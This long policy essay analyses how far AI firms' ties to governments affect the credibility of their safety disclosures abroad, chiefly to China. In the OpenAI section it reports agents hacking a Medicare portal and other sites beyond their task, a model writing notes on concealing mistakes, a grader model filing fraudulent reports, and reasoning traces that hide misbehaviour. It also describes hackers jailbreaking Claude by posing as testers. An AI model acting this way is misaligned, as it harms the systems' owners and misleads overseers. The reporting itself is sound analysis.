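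If Kydd is right, cutting a firm's ties to Washington would not be enough to make its disclosures credible. Executives who sincerely wanted to calm the rivalry would still have a reason to describe their models as harmless, or as terrifying if they thought fear would produce a treaty. Kydd allows that a source with no stake in the listener's decision, such as a stranger asked for the time, can be truthful, but AI firms have a large stake in how governments respond to them.

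The comparison has limits, since a mediator reports on somebody else and a developer reports on itself. A mediator also usually deals with the same governments again. Kydd's later article, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, found that a mediator biased toward one side fails to build trust in a single round, but that a wish to keep a reputation for honesty can overcome a limited amount of bias. Foreign governments might therefore give some credence to a firm with years of accurate reports, despite its contracts. It is harder to say how much bias a reputation can outweigh, and a firm might decide to sacrifice its reputation to protect one very large secret.

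### When the state wants to look strong

So far the American government has wanted China to think that American AI is safe. At other times it may want China to think that American AI is formidable, for instance to deter a cyberattack. The bias would then favor reports that make American AI look formidable, and China would have more reason to doubt those than reports that make it look safe.

An earlier version of the mediation paper, Kydd (2002), opens with such a case. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig tried to convince the Argentine generals that Britain would fight, then sent an envoy to tell their leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, the same thing in plain Spanish. Galtieri answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Haig's warning was true, but Washington sympathized with Britain and would have had the same reason to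 give the warning if it had been false.

Kydd contrasts this with Kosovo in 1999, when the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to accept a deal by warning that NATO was preparing to invade. The warning was credible because Russia was Serbia's friend. The two cases illustrate the theory but are weak tests of it. In Kosovo, for example, NATO had already been bombing Serbia for weeks, which gave Milosevic other reasons to settle.

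A firm's claim that its model can break into well-defended networks resembles Haig's message about the British. Suppose a firm tied to a government that wants to look strong reports danger for 95% of dangerous models and 50% of safe ones. After a report of danger, Beijing's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous should rise only to 66%. After a "safe" report, it should fall to 9%, half the figure for the independent firm, because reporting a weak model goes against the government's interest in looking strong.

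Real disclosures are often ambiguous. When a company reveals that its agents broke into another firm's systems, the news embarrasses its safety team but also advertises its technology, and developers know this. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that OpenAI kept an unusually candid report about a misbehaving internal model off its official account because it worried that people would see it as self-promotional hype.

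A rival learns much less from every report if it does not know the direction of the bias. The last row of this table assumes Beijing thinks the tied firm is equally likely to be reassuring or boasting.

| Firm | Reports danger if the model is dangerous | Reports danger if it is safe | Belief in danger after a "safe" report | Belief in danger after a "danger" report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 10% | 18% | 89% |
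| Tied, wants to reassure | 30% | 2% | 42% | 94% |
| Tied, wants to look strong | 95% | 50% | 9% | 66% |
| Tied, direction unknown | 62.5% | 26% | 34% | 71% |

Ties to a state make a firm's admissions more believable only to a reader who knows what the state wants. A reader who doesn't know can't tell which way the state would slant a report, and so finds both admissions and favorable reports less convincing than an independent firm's. China would find it hard to know what the United States wants, since Washington wants both to reassure Beijing about accidents and to deter it from attacks.

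A very suspicious reader may even believe a claim less after reading it. Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013) show in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* that negative information about a candidate can strengthen the good opinion of a voter who distrusts the source, even if that voter reasons correctly. The same could happen with a safety report. If Beijing thought that American firms issued special reassurances for 60% of dangerous models but only 40% of safe ones, a reassurance would raise its estimate of the probability that a model was dangerous from 50% to 60%.

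### Misleading without a false word

A firm can mislead its readers without publishing anything untrue. Suppose it builds ten models, five of them dangerous, and publishes accurate reports on the five safe models and one of the dangerous ones. A reader who does not know about the other four will conclude that one in six of the firm's models is dangerous, when half of them are.

Economists have studied speakers who can withhold evidence but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this work to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. In theory, such speakers reveal nearly everything. If readers know that a firm has test results, they will assume the worst about any it withholds, so the firm will publish any result that is better than the worst possible.

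The reasoning breaks down when readers do not know what evidence exists, and Beijing doesn't have a list of the models inside American laboratories. Ties to the state make this worse even when the firm is honest, because they give it legitimate reasons to stay silent. A missing test result could mean that the model did badly, or that the result falls under a nondisclosure term or a classified benchmark, as Executive Order 14409 might allow. When firms routinely have such reasons to omit results, readers can no longer assume the worst about every gap, and a firm that is hiding something becomes harder to notice.

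Silence also distorts comparisons between firms. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of cases from early 2026, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. The sevenfold difference could just as well come from how much each company chose to publish as from how often its models misbehave. The collection warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies never reported or never caught. A foreign ministry that judged firms by counting their admissions would penalize the company that disclosed more.

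### How much of the bias comes from the state?

Comparing a tied firm with an independent one makes the independent one look more credible than it is, because it still has commercial reasons to slant its reports. Suppose commercial pressure alone leads a firm to report danger for 50% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. A "safe" report would then lower Beijing's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous to 34%. If adding state ties raised that figure to 42%, the difference would be 8 percentage points, compared with 24 in the original example. The more a firm's commercial incentives have already reduced its credibility, the less state ties can reduce it further.

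Commercial and state biases could offset each other or add up. If a firm exaggerates its models' capabilities for investors while its government wants to play them down to Beijing, the firm might publish something close to the truth. In Crawford and Sobel's game, a sender with a commercial bias of 1/20 can convey at most three distinct messages, and adding a state bias of 1/20 in the same direction reduces that to two. Beijing would have to estimate both biases for each firm, and probably for each topic.

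A foreign government would also have to estimate a firm's ties from outside, which is a serious problem for honest firms. How much a reader trusts a report depends on the ties the reader thinks exist. If a firm is independent but Beijing thinks it is tied, Beijing still puts the chance of danger at 42% after a "safe" report, when the evidence justifies 18%, and it prepares for a threat that probably isn't there. If a firm has hidden ties and Beijing thinks it is independent, Beijing's estimate falls to 18% when it should be 42%. Cutting real ties would make a firm's reports more accurate, but the firm might gain little until foreign governments noticed.

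The best evidence that governments reason this way comes from how the United States views China. In his Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) studies how easily one state can tell whether another's technology is civilian or military. He argues that this depends on the country as well as the technology. The more a state directs its private firms, and the more its civilian and military industries mix, the harder it is for foreigners to accept a peaceful explanation.

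Kot traces American export controls since the 1990s. Washington used to approve sales to Chinese civilian users and refuse sales that would directly help the military. As more Chinese companies appeared to have links with the People's Liberation Army, American officials found this distinction harder to maintain and moved toward restrictions on the whole country. The policy would also have hurt Chinese firms with no military business.

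Kot's evidence is not enough to predict that Beijing will treat OpenAI as Washington treated Chinese technology companies. He studied only one country's view of one rival, which he says limits how widely his theory applies, and he was explaining trade policy rather than whether governments believe company reports. He also warns against a simple contrast between a free-market America and a state-run China. Still, American officials who say that a Pentagon contract does not make a company an arm of the state are asking for a distinction that their own government has largely stopped making about China. Beijing's actual response has been mixed.

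The effect of a report also depends on what other information its readers have. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) review experiments in which people judged used-car prices or formed impressions of strangers. A piece of information affected their judgments less when they had more pieces, and when the other pieces came from more credible sources. Chinese officials have their own laboratories, analysts and spies, so a company's report may have little effect on them even when they consider it honest.

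But those domestic sources know less about American models than the American firms do. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a loyal but less informed adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. The leader tolerates some bias in the informed adviser, and sometimes drops the loyal one to keep the informed one truthful, but replaces the informed adviser if the bias grows too large. If Beijing reasons similarly, moderate ties would only make it discount American disclosures, but very close ties could make it stop using them.

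### OpenAI's admissions in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI published an unusual amount of bad news about itself, beginning with the July break-in at Hugging Face. In early September, outsiders revealed that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, Reuters reported that the company had known for weeks and kept quiet while it dealt with criticism over Hugging Face. OpenAI answered that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

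The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI may have had no clear duty to report the episode. The European code of practice it signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit either category.

On September 16, OpenAI released a procedure for tracking and disclosing this kind of behavior, along with six reports (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). A month later the list had grown to 19 cases. Some are embarrassing. During training, one model left notes for its later runs about concealing mistakes, including the line "Be transparent only if asked". Another model, which OpenAI uses to grade its other models, tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

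The American government seems to have little to gain by inventing these stories, unless it wanted to frighten people with how cunning the models are. Beijing can reasonably accept that the incidents happened, but it has less reason to assume that the list is complete. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still conceal cases, and that researchers and journalists had reported some incidents before the company did. When a firm admits to an incident that others have already found, it confirms that the incident happened, but the admission is poor evidence of whether the firm would disclose one that nobody else knew about.

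The Australian parliament later received almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach of an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the events. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

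OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on September 10, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its staff knew about it. The email described how the model had gotten in, offered a briefing, and said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records. But OpenAI sent it at 2:42 a.m. to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

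The Australian government made the breach public on September 24 (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he described the hack in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed.

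This delay could have happened without an order from Washington. OpenAI did not notice the breach for weeks, then took about a month to write, and the Australian agency was slow to read the email. An independent company could have made the same mistakes as OpenAI. Albanese was also dealing with a company from an allied country and could complain directly to its chief executive. If an OpenAI agent had broken into a Chinese ministry and Beijing had learned of it 83 days later, Chinese officials would have had to consider whether American agencies had used the time to study how the agent got in. Even an accurate email from OpenAI could not have ruled this out.

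Companies may admit future problems even later, or never, for technical reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found its Astra model's written reasoning much less revealing of potential misbehavior than its predecessor's. A company cannot disclose misbehavior it has not noticed, but a foreign government will find it hard to tell whether the company missed the problem or hid it.

OpenAI's public reports also leave out details that matter most to the victims. In one of the two cases it marked as critical in October, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. OpenAI did not name the government, and it did not immediately reply when Fortune asked (Forlini, 2026, in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). It may have had good reasons for withholding the name, such as giving the agency time to fix the flaw. But a health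 ministry that read the report and had heard nothing from OpenAI could not tell whether the website was its own.

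## How has China received reports from American technology firms?

Chinese officials have responded publicly to many reports by American technology companies, usually because the reports accused China of wrongdoing. These responses are the most direct evidence of how Beijing treats information from firms with ties to Washington. They are hard to interpret, though, because a government accused of spying has a reason to deny it no matter who makes the accusation.

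### Three accusations of hacking

In June 2023 Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, reported that hackers had exploited a flaw in Barracuda Networks' email system. Their targets included foreign ministries in Southeast Asia and trade offices in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Mandiant concluded that the hackers were spying for China, based partly on evidence of motive. The Associated Press' *China calls Google’s hacking claims ‘far-fetched and unprofessional’* (2023) reports that they had searched for the email accounts of people working for governments of interest to China who were taking part in diplomatic meetings at the time. An ordinary criminal gang would have little use for those emails.

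A foreign ministry spokesman, Wang Wenbin, called the report "far-fetched and unprofessional" and said that American security companies had become "accomplices" in their government's smears of other countries. The remarks that the Associated Press quotes do not mention specific business ties, though six months earlier the Pentagon had chosen Google and Microsoft among the suppliers for a cloud-computing program worth up to $9 billion.

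Wang argued more persuasively that the American security industry rarely reports on American hacking. Chinese investigators later supported this by citing Microsoft's system for naming hacking groups, which had categories for eight countries but none for the United States or its closest intelligence allies. The gap in reporting may be innocent, because American companies mostly protect American and allied customers and so mostly see attacks on them, but it still gives readers a one-sided picture.

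Those investigators were replying to a different accusation. On May 24, 2023, Microsoft reported that a state-sponsored group in China, which it named Volt Typhoon, was breaking into critical infrastructure networks in the United States. The cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a warning the same day and used Microsoft's report as their main reference, so the company and the governments had evidently prepared the accusation together.

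China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) answered in April 2024 with *Volt Typhoon* (2024), which it produced with a national laboratory and the Chinese security company 360. CVERC complained that neither Microsoft nor the governments had explained in detail why they blamed China. But they had published technical indicators, which are traces of an attack that other people can look for, and CVERC built its case on these:

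1. It collected the digital fingerprints of 29 malicious files and looked them up in VirusTotal, a Google service that stores information about suspicious files. It found 13 of them.
2. VirusTotal linked these files to five internet addresses.
3. All five addresses also had links to Dark Power, a ransomware gang that the American security firm ThreatMon had described in 2023.
4. CVERC concluded that Volt Typhoon was more likely a criminal group, and that American agencies had invented the connection to the Chinese state to get more money from Congress. Microsoft and other companies, it alleged, wanted bigger government contracts.

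The third step is weak because CVERC itself found that the five addresses were linked to many attacks, so they aren't specific to Dark Power. The theory about money relied on timing. Four senior American officials had testified about Volt Typhoon on January 31, 2024, a few days before the president's budget request was due. That might explain why they wanted publicity, but it isn't evidence that they made anything up.

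CVERC also noticed that a list of addresses in the table of contents of ThreatMon's report seemed to be missing, and its investigators found the list by moving a picture on the back cover. In a second report, in July 2024, CVERC quoted an anonymous ThreatMon insider who supposedly said that intelligence agencies had manipulated the company into removing the addresses. ThreatMon's chief technology officer, Gökhan Yüceler, denied this in The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims*, saying that the company had removed the addresses because further analysis suggested they might be wrong. Trellix, another American company whose research CVERC had used, also said that its work did not support the connection.

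The third report, CVERC's *Volt Typhoon III*, followed in October. It called the affair an American "False Flag" operation and used leaked documents to describe how the NSA obtains data from Microsoft, Google and other companies. *China's Influence Ops*, by SentinelLABS, the research arm of an American security company, found no new evidence in CVERC's report, but noted that CVERC had traced former American officials' moves to organizations linked to Microsoft. Chinese investigators therefore pay attention to careers that cross between government and industry.

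SentinelLABS was suspicious of CVERC for much the same reason, citing cooperation between Chinese companies and the state. It described a routine in which a Chinese security company analyzes old American leaks, CVERC adds to the analysis or co-writes it, and state media publish it in English. It concluded that the Chinese government directs this work.

However, CVERC did use information from companies with ties to Washington. It rejected Microsoft's conclusion but used Microsoft's file fingerprints, along with ThreatMon's research and data from VirusTotal, which belongs to Google. Only ten months earlier, the foreign ministry had included a Google subsidiary among the "accomplices". The investigators may have been picking whatever helped their case. Still, Chinese officials will apparently use data published by American companies if they can examine it themselves.

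Anthropic gave them much less to examine. In November 2025 it announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. The hackers had broken the attack into small tasks and told Claude they worked for security firms testing their clients' defenses. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the model did 80 to 90% of the work.

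Anthropic, then still a Pentagon contractor, also wrote that it had "coordinated with authorities" during its ten-day investigation, but it did not name them or describe what they contributed. A Chinese reader therefore could not tell whether the company had identified the hackers on its own or with help from American intelligence.

A foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said the next day that he was not familiar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence". The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times story, reports this reply and notes that Anthropic had not revealed how it discovered the attack, how it identified the hackers or which organizations they had targeted.

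Independent experts complained about the same gaps. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the report contained no technical indicators and nothing that defenders could act on. A security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, thought the disclosure made good advertising. These criticisms would apply equally to a company with no government contracts, so Lin's similar complaint is poor evidence that Anthropic's ties hurt its credibility.

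Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, explained some of the company's reasons for blaming China in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he had more evidence that he could not reveal.

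Klein also said that Anthropic had privately shared technical indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This may have been sensible, since publishing the indicators could have helped the hackers avoid detection. But it meant that organizations that already worked with Anthropic got the best evidence, while China's foreign ministry had only the published report to judge.

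### Accusations of copying

In 2026 the main accusation changed from hacking to distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of "industrial-scale distillation attacks", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. Just Security reports that the campaigns disclosed that February used fraudulent accounts and bypassed the American companies' defenses.

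The U.S. government also made the accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based groups of "industrial-scale" copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House planned to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate their defenses. China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

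On September 8 the NSA, CISA and FBI used the same phrase in the title of a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

The repeated phrase doesn't prove that anybody coordinated a message. The agencies presumably got much of their evidence from the companies, which hold the records of who used their models. If so, Beijing has no reason to treat the agencies' advisory as independent confirmation of the companies' allegations, because a mistake in those records would appear in both.

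The advisory was unusually detailed. It matched each Chinese company with particular American models and described how the companies had bought access through gray-market resellers. In the passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot, however, the agencies don't explain how they know which models the companies copied, and they appear to have made at least one error. They say DeepSeek did its copying between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025.

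In their recorded replies, Chinese officials spoke in general terms instead of attacking that error. The foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance, according to the Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Four of the companies did not immediately respond to the agency's questions. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* noted that the ministry had not addressed the allegations against any particular company.

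China's commerce ministry came closer to discussing the facts. It called the charges groundless but also described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry objects to the United States presenting distillation as aggression and threatens countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies. It doesn't clearly deny that Chinese companies trained on American models' answers. Hacking is harder to defend as normal business, which may be why Chinese officials deny it more completely.

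The advisory could also make other American disclosures harder to check. It recommends that AI companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, which might be a reasonable defense against copying. But a Chinese laboratory testing the accuracy of an American model's system card could easily look like a copier, since both send large numbers of unusual questions. After September, the laboratory would have to wonder whether it was getting the same answers as other customers, and if the results differed from the system card, whether the card was wrong or the company had deliberately altered the answers.

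### Disclosures that Beijing took seriously

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a strong ability to find and exploit software flaws. It decided not to release the model to the public and instead gave a limited version to a small group of companies, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could improve their defenses. The group included Apple, Google and Microsoft, but no Chinese companies.

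There were good reasons to be skeptical of the announcement. Commentators expected Anthropic to sell shares to the public soon, and it would benefit if people believed it had a uniquely powerful product. Most of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched or awaiting disclosure, so Anthropic could not publish the details. Outsiders could examine only a few examples, such as a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg.

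Yet few Chinese commentators loudly doubted the claims, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, which translated a selection of their reactions. Some suspected a commercial motive. A writer for Founder Park, an outlet for entrepreneurs, imagined Anthropic warning companies about dangerous hackers and then charging for protection. The writer joked that "collecting protection money makes money too", which works as a joke only if the threat is real. The influencer account Cyber Zen Heart thought that the limited release reflected both real caution and a wish to control prices. Neither dismissed the model's abilities.

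Other commentators were worried. China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC warned that Glasswing's members would learn about flaws and fix them first, while Chinese companies using the same software would have to find them unaided. An anonymous Chinese security researcher was more careful and prefaced a gloomy joke about the profession's future with "If everything in [Anthropic's red-teaming technical blog] is true". (ChinaTalk also found some sympathy for Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon.)

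Chinese officials reportedly shared the concern. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* summarizes a Bloomberg story in which people familiar with the matter said that officials saw Mythos as a potential offensive cyber weapon and resented China's lack of access to it. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, publicly named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, though he did not accuse anyone of using them against China.

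Mythos may also have helped restart official talks on AI. On April 24, 17 days after Mythos was announced, an American Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda for the coming summit in Beijing. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by an author who has taken part in unofficial exchanges between the two countries, suggests that the model was one important reason, though this is informed speculation. China's foreign ministry said only that it had no information about the talks.

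By September, Chinese officials had more evidence than Anthropic's own statements. In June the American government had considered the risk serious enough to cut off foreign access to the model, which cost Anthropic business. Large companies had joined Glasswing, and outsiders could examine the flaws those companies patched. Chen may have found these actions more persuasive than anything Anthropic wrote. He also had his own reason to emphasize the danger, since a security minister can cite a foreign threat when asking for more power and money. CVERC had accused American agencies of using foreign threats this way.

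Beijing also acted on an embarrassing disclosure that summer from Anthropic, which confirmed that it had hidden code in its programming tool, Claude Code, to track users' locations as part of its effort to stop distillation. About a week later, China's National Vulnerability Database warned that versions from April to late June contained a "backdoor" that could send sensitive information abroad without users' consent. Anthropic replied that people in China should not have been using the product (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*).

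The Chinese agency told developers to uninstall those versions or upgrade to the latest one, from which it said Anthropic had removed the code. It was therefore willing to tell people that the new version was safe, even though it had just accused the company of spying on them. This did not necessarily mean it trusted Anthropic, because specialists can inspect software that runs on a user's own computer, though not a model that stays in an American data center.

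These two cases suggest that China rejects accusations against itself but believes American companies' claims about their own products. Another episode from September complicates this pattern. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers slowed down, and calling for continued limits on chip sales to China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman responded by criticizing "fearmongering" and that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

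Amodei's warning about agents was at least as alarming as the claims about Mythos, and Chen was issuing his own warning at about the same time. But only Amodei's essay asked the American government to restrict China. Chinese officials may respond less to whether a statement concerns a model's abilities than to the consequences of agreeing with it. They can use a warning about Mythos to justify stronger defenses or to complain about unequal access, but accepting Amodei's whole argument would mean endorsing restrictions on their own industry.

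### The limits of public denials as evidence

| Disclosure | What outsiders could check | Visible role of the US government | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant on email hacking, 2023 | The flaw, which Barracuda had announced | None in the accusation itself | Security firms are "accomplices" |
| Microsoft on Volt Typhoon, 2023 | File fingerprints and other indicators | Joint warning on the same day | Three reports alleging fabrication |
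| Anthropic on hacking with Claude, 2025 | Very little | Coordination with unnamed authorities | "Accusations made without evidence" |
| Copying of American models, 2026 | Names of companies and models, but not usage records | White House memo and joint advisory | Charges are groundless and distillation is normal |
| Anthropic on Mythos, 2026 | A few flaws | Foreign access cut off in June | Officials reportedly alarmed |
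| Anthropic on tracking code, 2026 | The software itself | None reported | Warning to uninstall or upgrade |

Chinese officials respond in much the same way to all accusers, whatever their ties to the American state, which suggests that those ties don't cause the denials. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized internet domains that it said Chinese hackers were using. Lin replied that the American statement "lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head", according to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026). Anthropic, a private company, had received a milder version of the same answer.

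Chinese officials also use the word "accomplices" for parties other than American contractors. In July 2026, after the United States and Paraguay made claims about Chinese hacking, Lin urged "relevant countries" not to become accomplices in spreading false information, according to Global Times' *China opposes spreading false cybersecurity information for political purposes* (2026). The remark suggests that a company or country can earn the label by joining an American accusation, whether or not it has Pentagon contracts.

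A clean test would need a company with no government ties that made the same accusation with the same evidence, and none of these cases includes one. Even an American company that refused all government work might not be enough, because Chinese officials could distrust it for being American. A security firm from a country that Beijing considers neutral would be a better comparison.

China's responses to hacking accusations are also a poor measure of how credible it finds the accuser, because the government can often find out from its own agencies whether they carried out an attack. If they did, it may deny a Microsoft report that it fully believes. If they didn't, even a company with an excellent reputation and no defense or intelligence ties would fail to persuade it.

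For the same reason, outsiders can learn almost nothing from a denial. If China denied 95% of true accusations and all false ones, someone who thought an accusation had a 50% chance of being true should lower that estimate only to 49% after a denial. The commerce ministry's statement on distillation is more informative because it contains something that an automatic denial would not.

Officials' private beliefs can also differ from their public statements. They might dismiss a report in public while their security services act on it, or exaggerate their fear of an American model to win sympathy abroad. The Bloomberg story about Mythos is valuable because it describes private views, but its sources are unnamed. Beijing wanted concessions on AI before the September summit, so some of those sources may have wanted Washington to hear that China was worried.

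Mythos is a better test than hacking because Beijing could not see the model and needed outside information about it. But a government can take a threat seriously even if it thinks the threat is probably not real. Suppose China would spend 1 unit of resources to prepare for a dangerous model, and that preparing would prevent a loss of 20 units if the model did turn out to be dangerous. China should then prepare whenever it thinks the chance of danger is above 5%. An announcement that raised its estimate from 2% to 10% would be enough, even though China would still think the company was probably exaggerating.

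A reassuring report has to meet a much higher standard than an alarming one. Under the same assumptions, China should relax only if a report brings the chance of danger below 5%. In the previous section's invented example, the chance was still 18% after the independent firm's "safe" report and 42% after the tied firm's, so neither report would justify relaxing. China could therefore act on American companies' alarming claims and ignore their reassuring ones even if it trusted both equally.

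None of the six disclosures was a reassurance, so they offer no direct evidence of how China would respond to an American company's report that its model is safe. The closest evidence comes from the unofficial exchanges that Geopolitechs describes. Many Chinese policy analysts in those exchanges doubt that American proposals for cooperation on AI safety are aimed at mutual security, and some worry that joint testing could be used to spy on Chinese companies. They mainly blame American policies, such as the limits on chips and the treatment of AI as a contest that only one side can win, which would not change if a company gave up its Pentagon contracts.

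## Did Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon make the firm look independent abroad?

In 2026 Anthropic lost its Pentagon business because it refused terms the Pentagon demanded, and it sued when the government punished it. A company could hardly give foreigners clearer evidence that it makes its own decisions. If such a refusal can earn trust in Beijing, Chinese officials and commentators should have shown some of that trust in what they said about Anthropic over the following months.

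### The refusal and the punishment

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its timeline of the dispute on a later court ruling. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. Anthropic refused on February 26.

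The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic but allowed six months to hand over its work to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The government had previously reserved such measures for companies with links to foreign adversaries.

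The military did not stop using Claude right away after the ban, and reportedly used it in the Iran war (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by September 1, but within a month told them to disregard the order for now. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times story reposted by ChinaTechNews, reports that the NSA still had permission to use Anthropic's Mythos model and that officials were testing whether it could break into highly protected foreign networks.

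Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic went to two courts, which disagreed. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to buy from other suppliers. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation.

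On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. The Pentagon missed its own early-September deadline for removing Claude. On September 11 it was still planning to move its classified work elsewhere by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. A month later, the technology chief of Palantir, a military software supplier, said in an interview that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic, as Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*.

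### Was it a costly signal?

A refusal is good evidence of independence only if a company under its government's control would have been unlikely to make it. Giving up the contract alone was fairly cheap, since it was worth up to $200 million, about 1% of the roughly $20 billion in annual revenue that Quartz's *Can the U.S. win an AI arms race against China* attributes to Anthropic. The punishment cost much more, with Anthropic reporting billions of dollars in lost business.

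How strongly the dispute signals independence, though, depends on how much harm the company expected when it made its decision. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Duffy writes that Amodei did not expect the government to label his company a national security threat. He had some warning, since a senior defense official had told Axios more than a week before the deadline that the Pentagon would make Anthropic "pay a price".

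Anthropic's behavior after February is therefore better evidence of independence than the refusal itself. By then it knew the consequences and could have given in, but it kept fighting while preparing to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus warned investors that the government's actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

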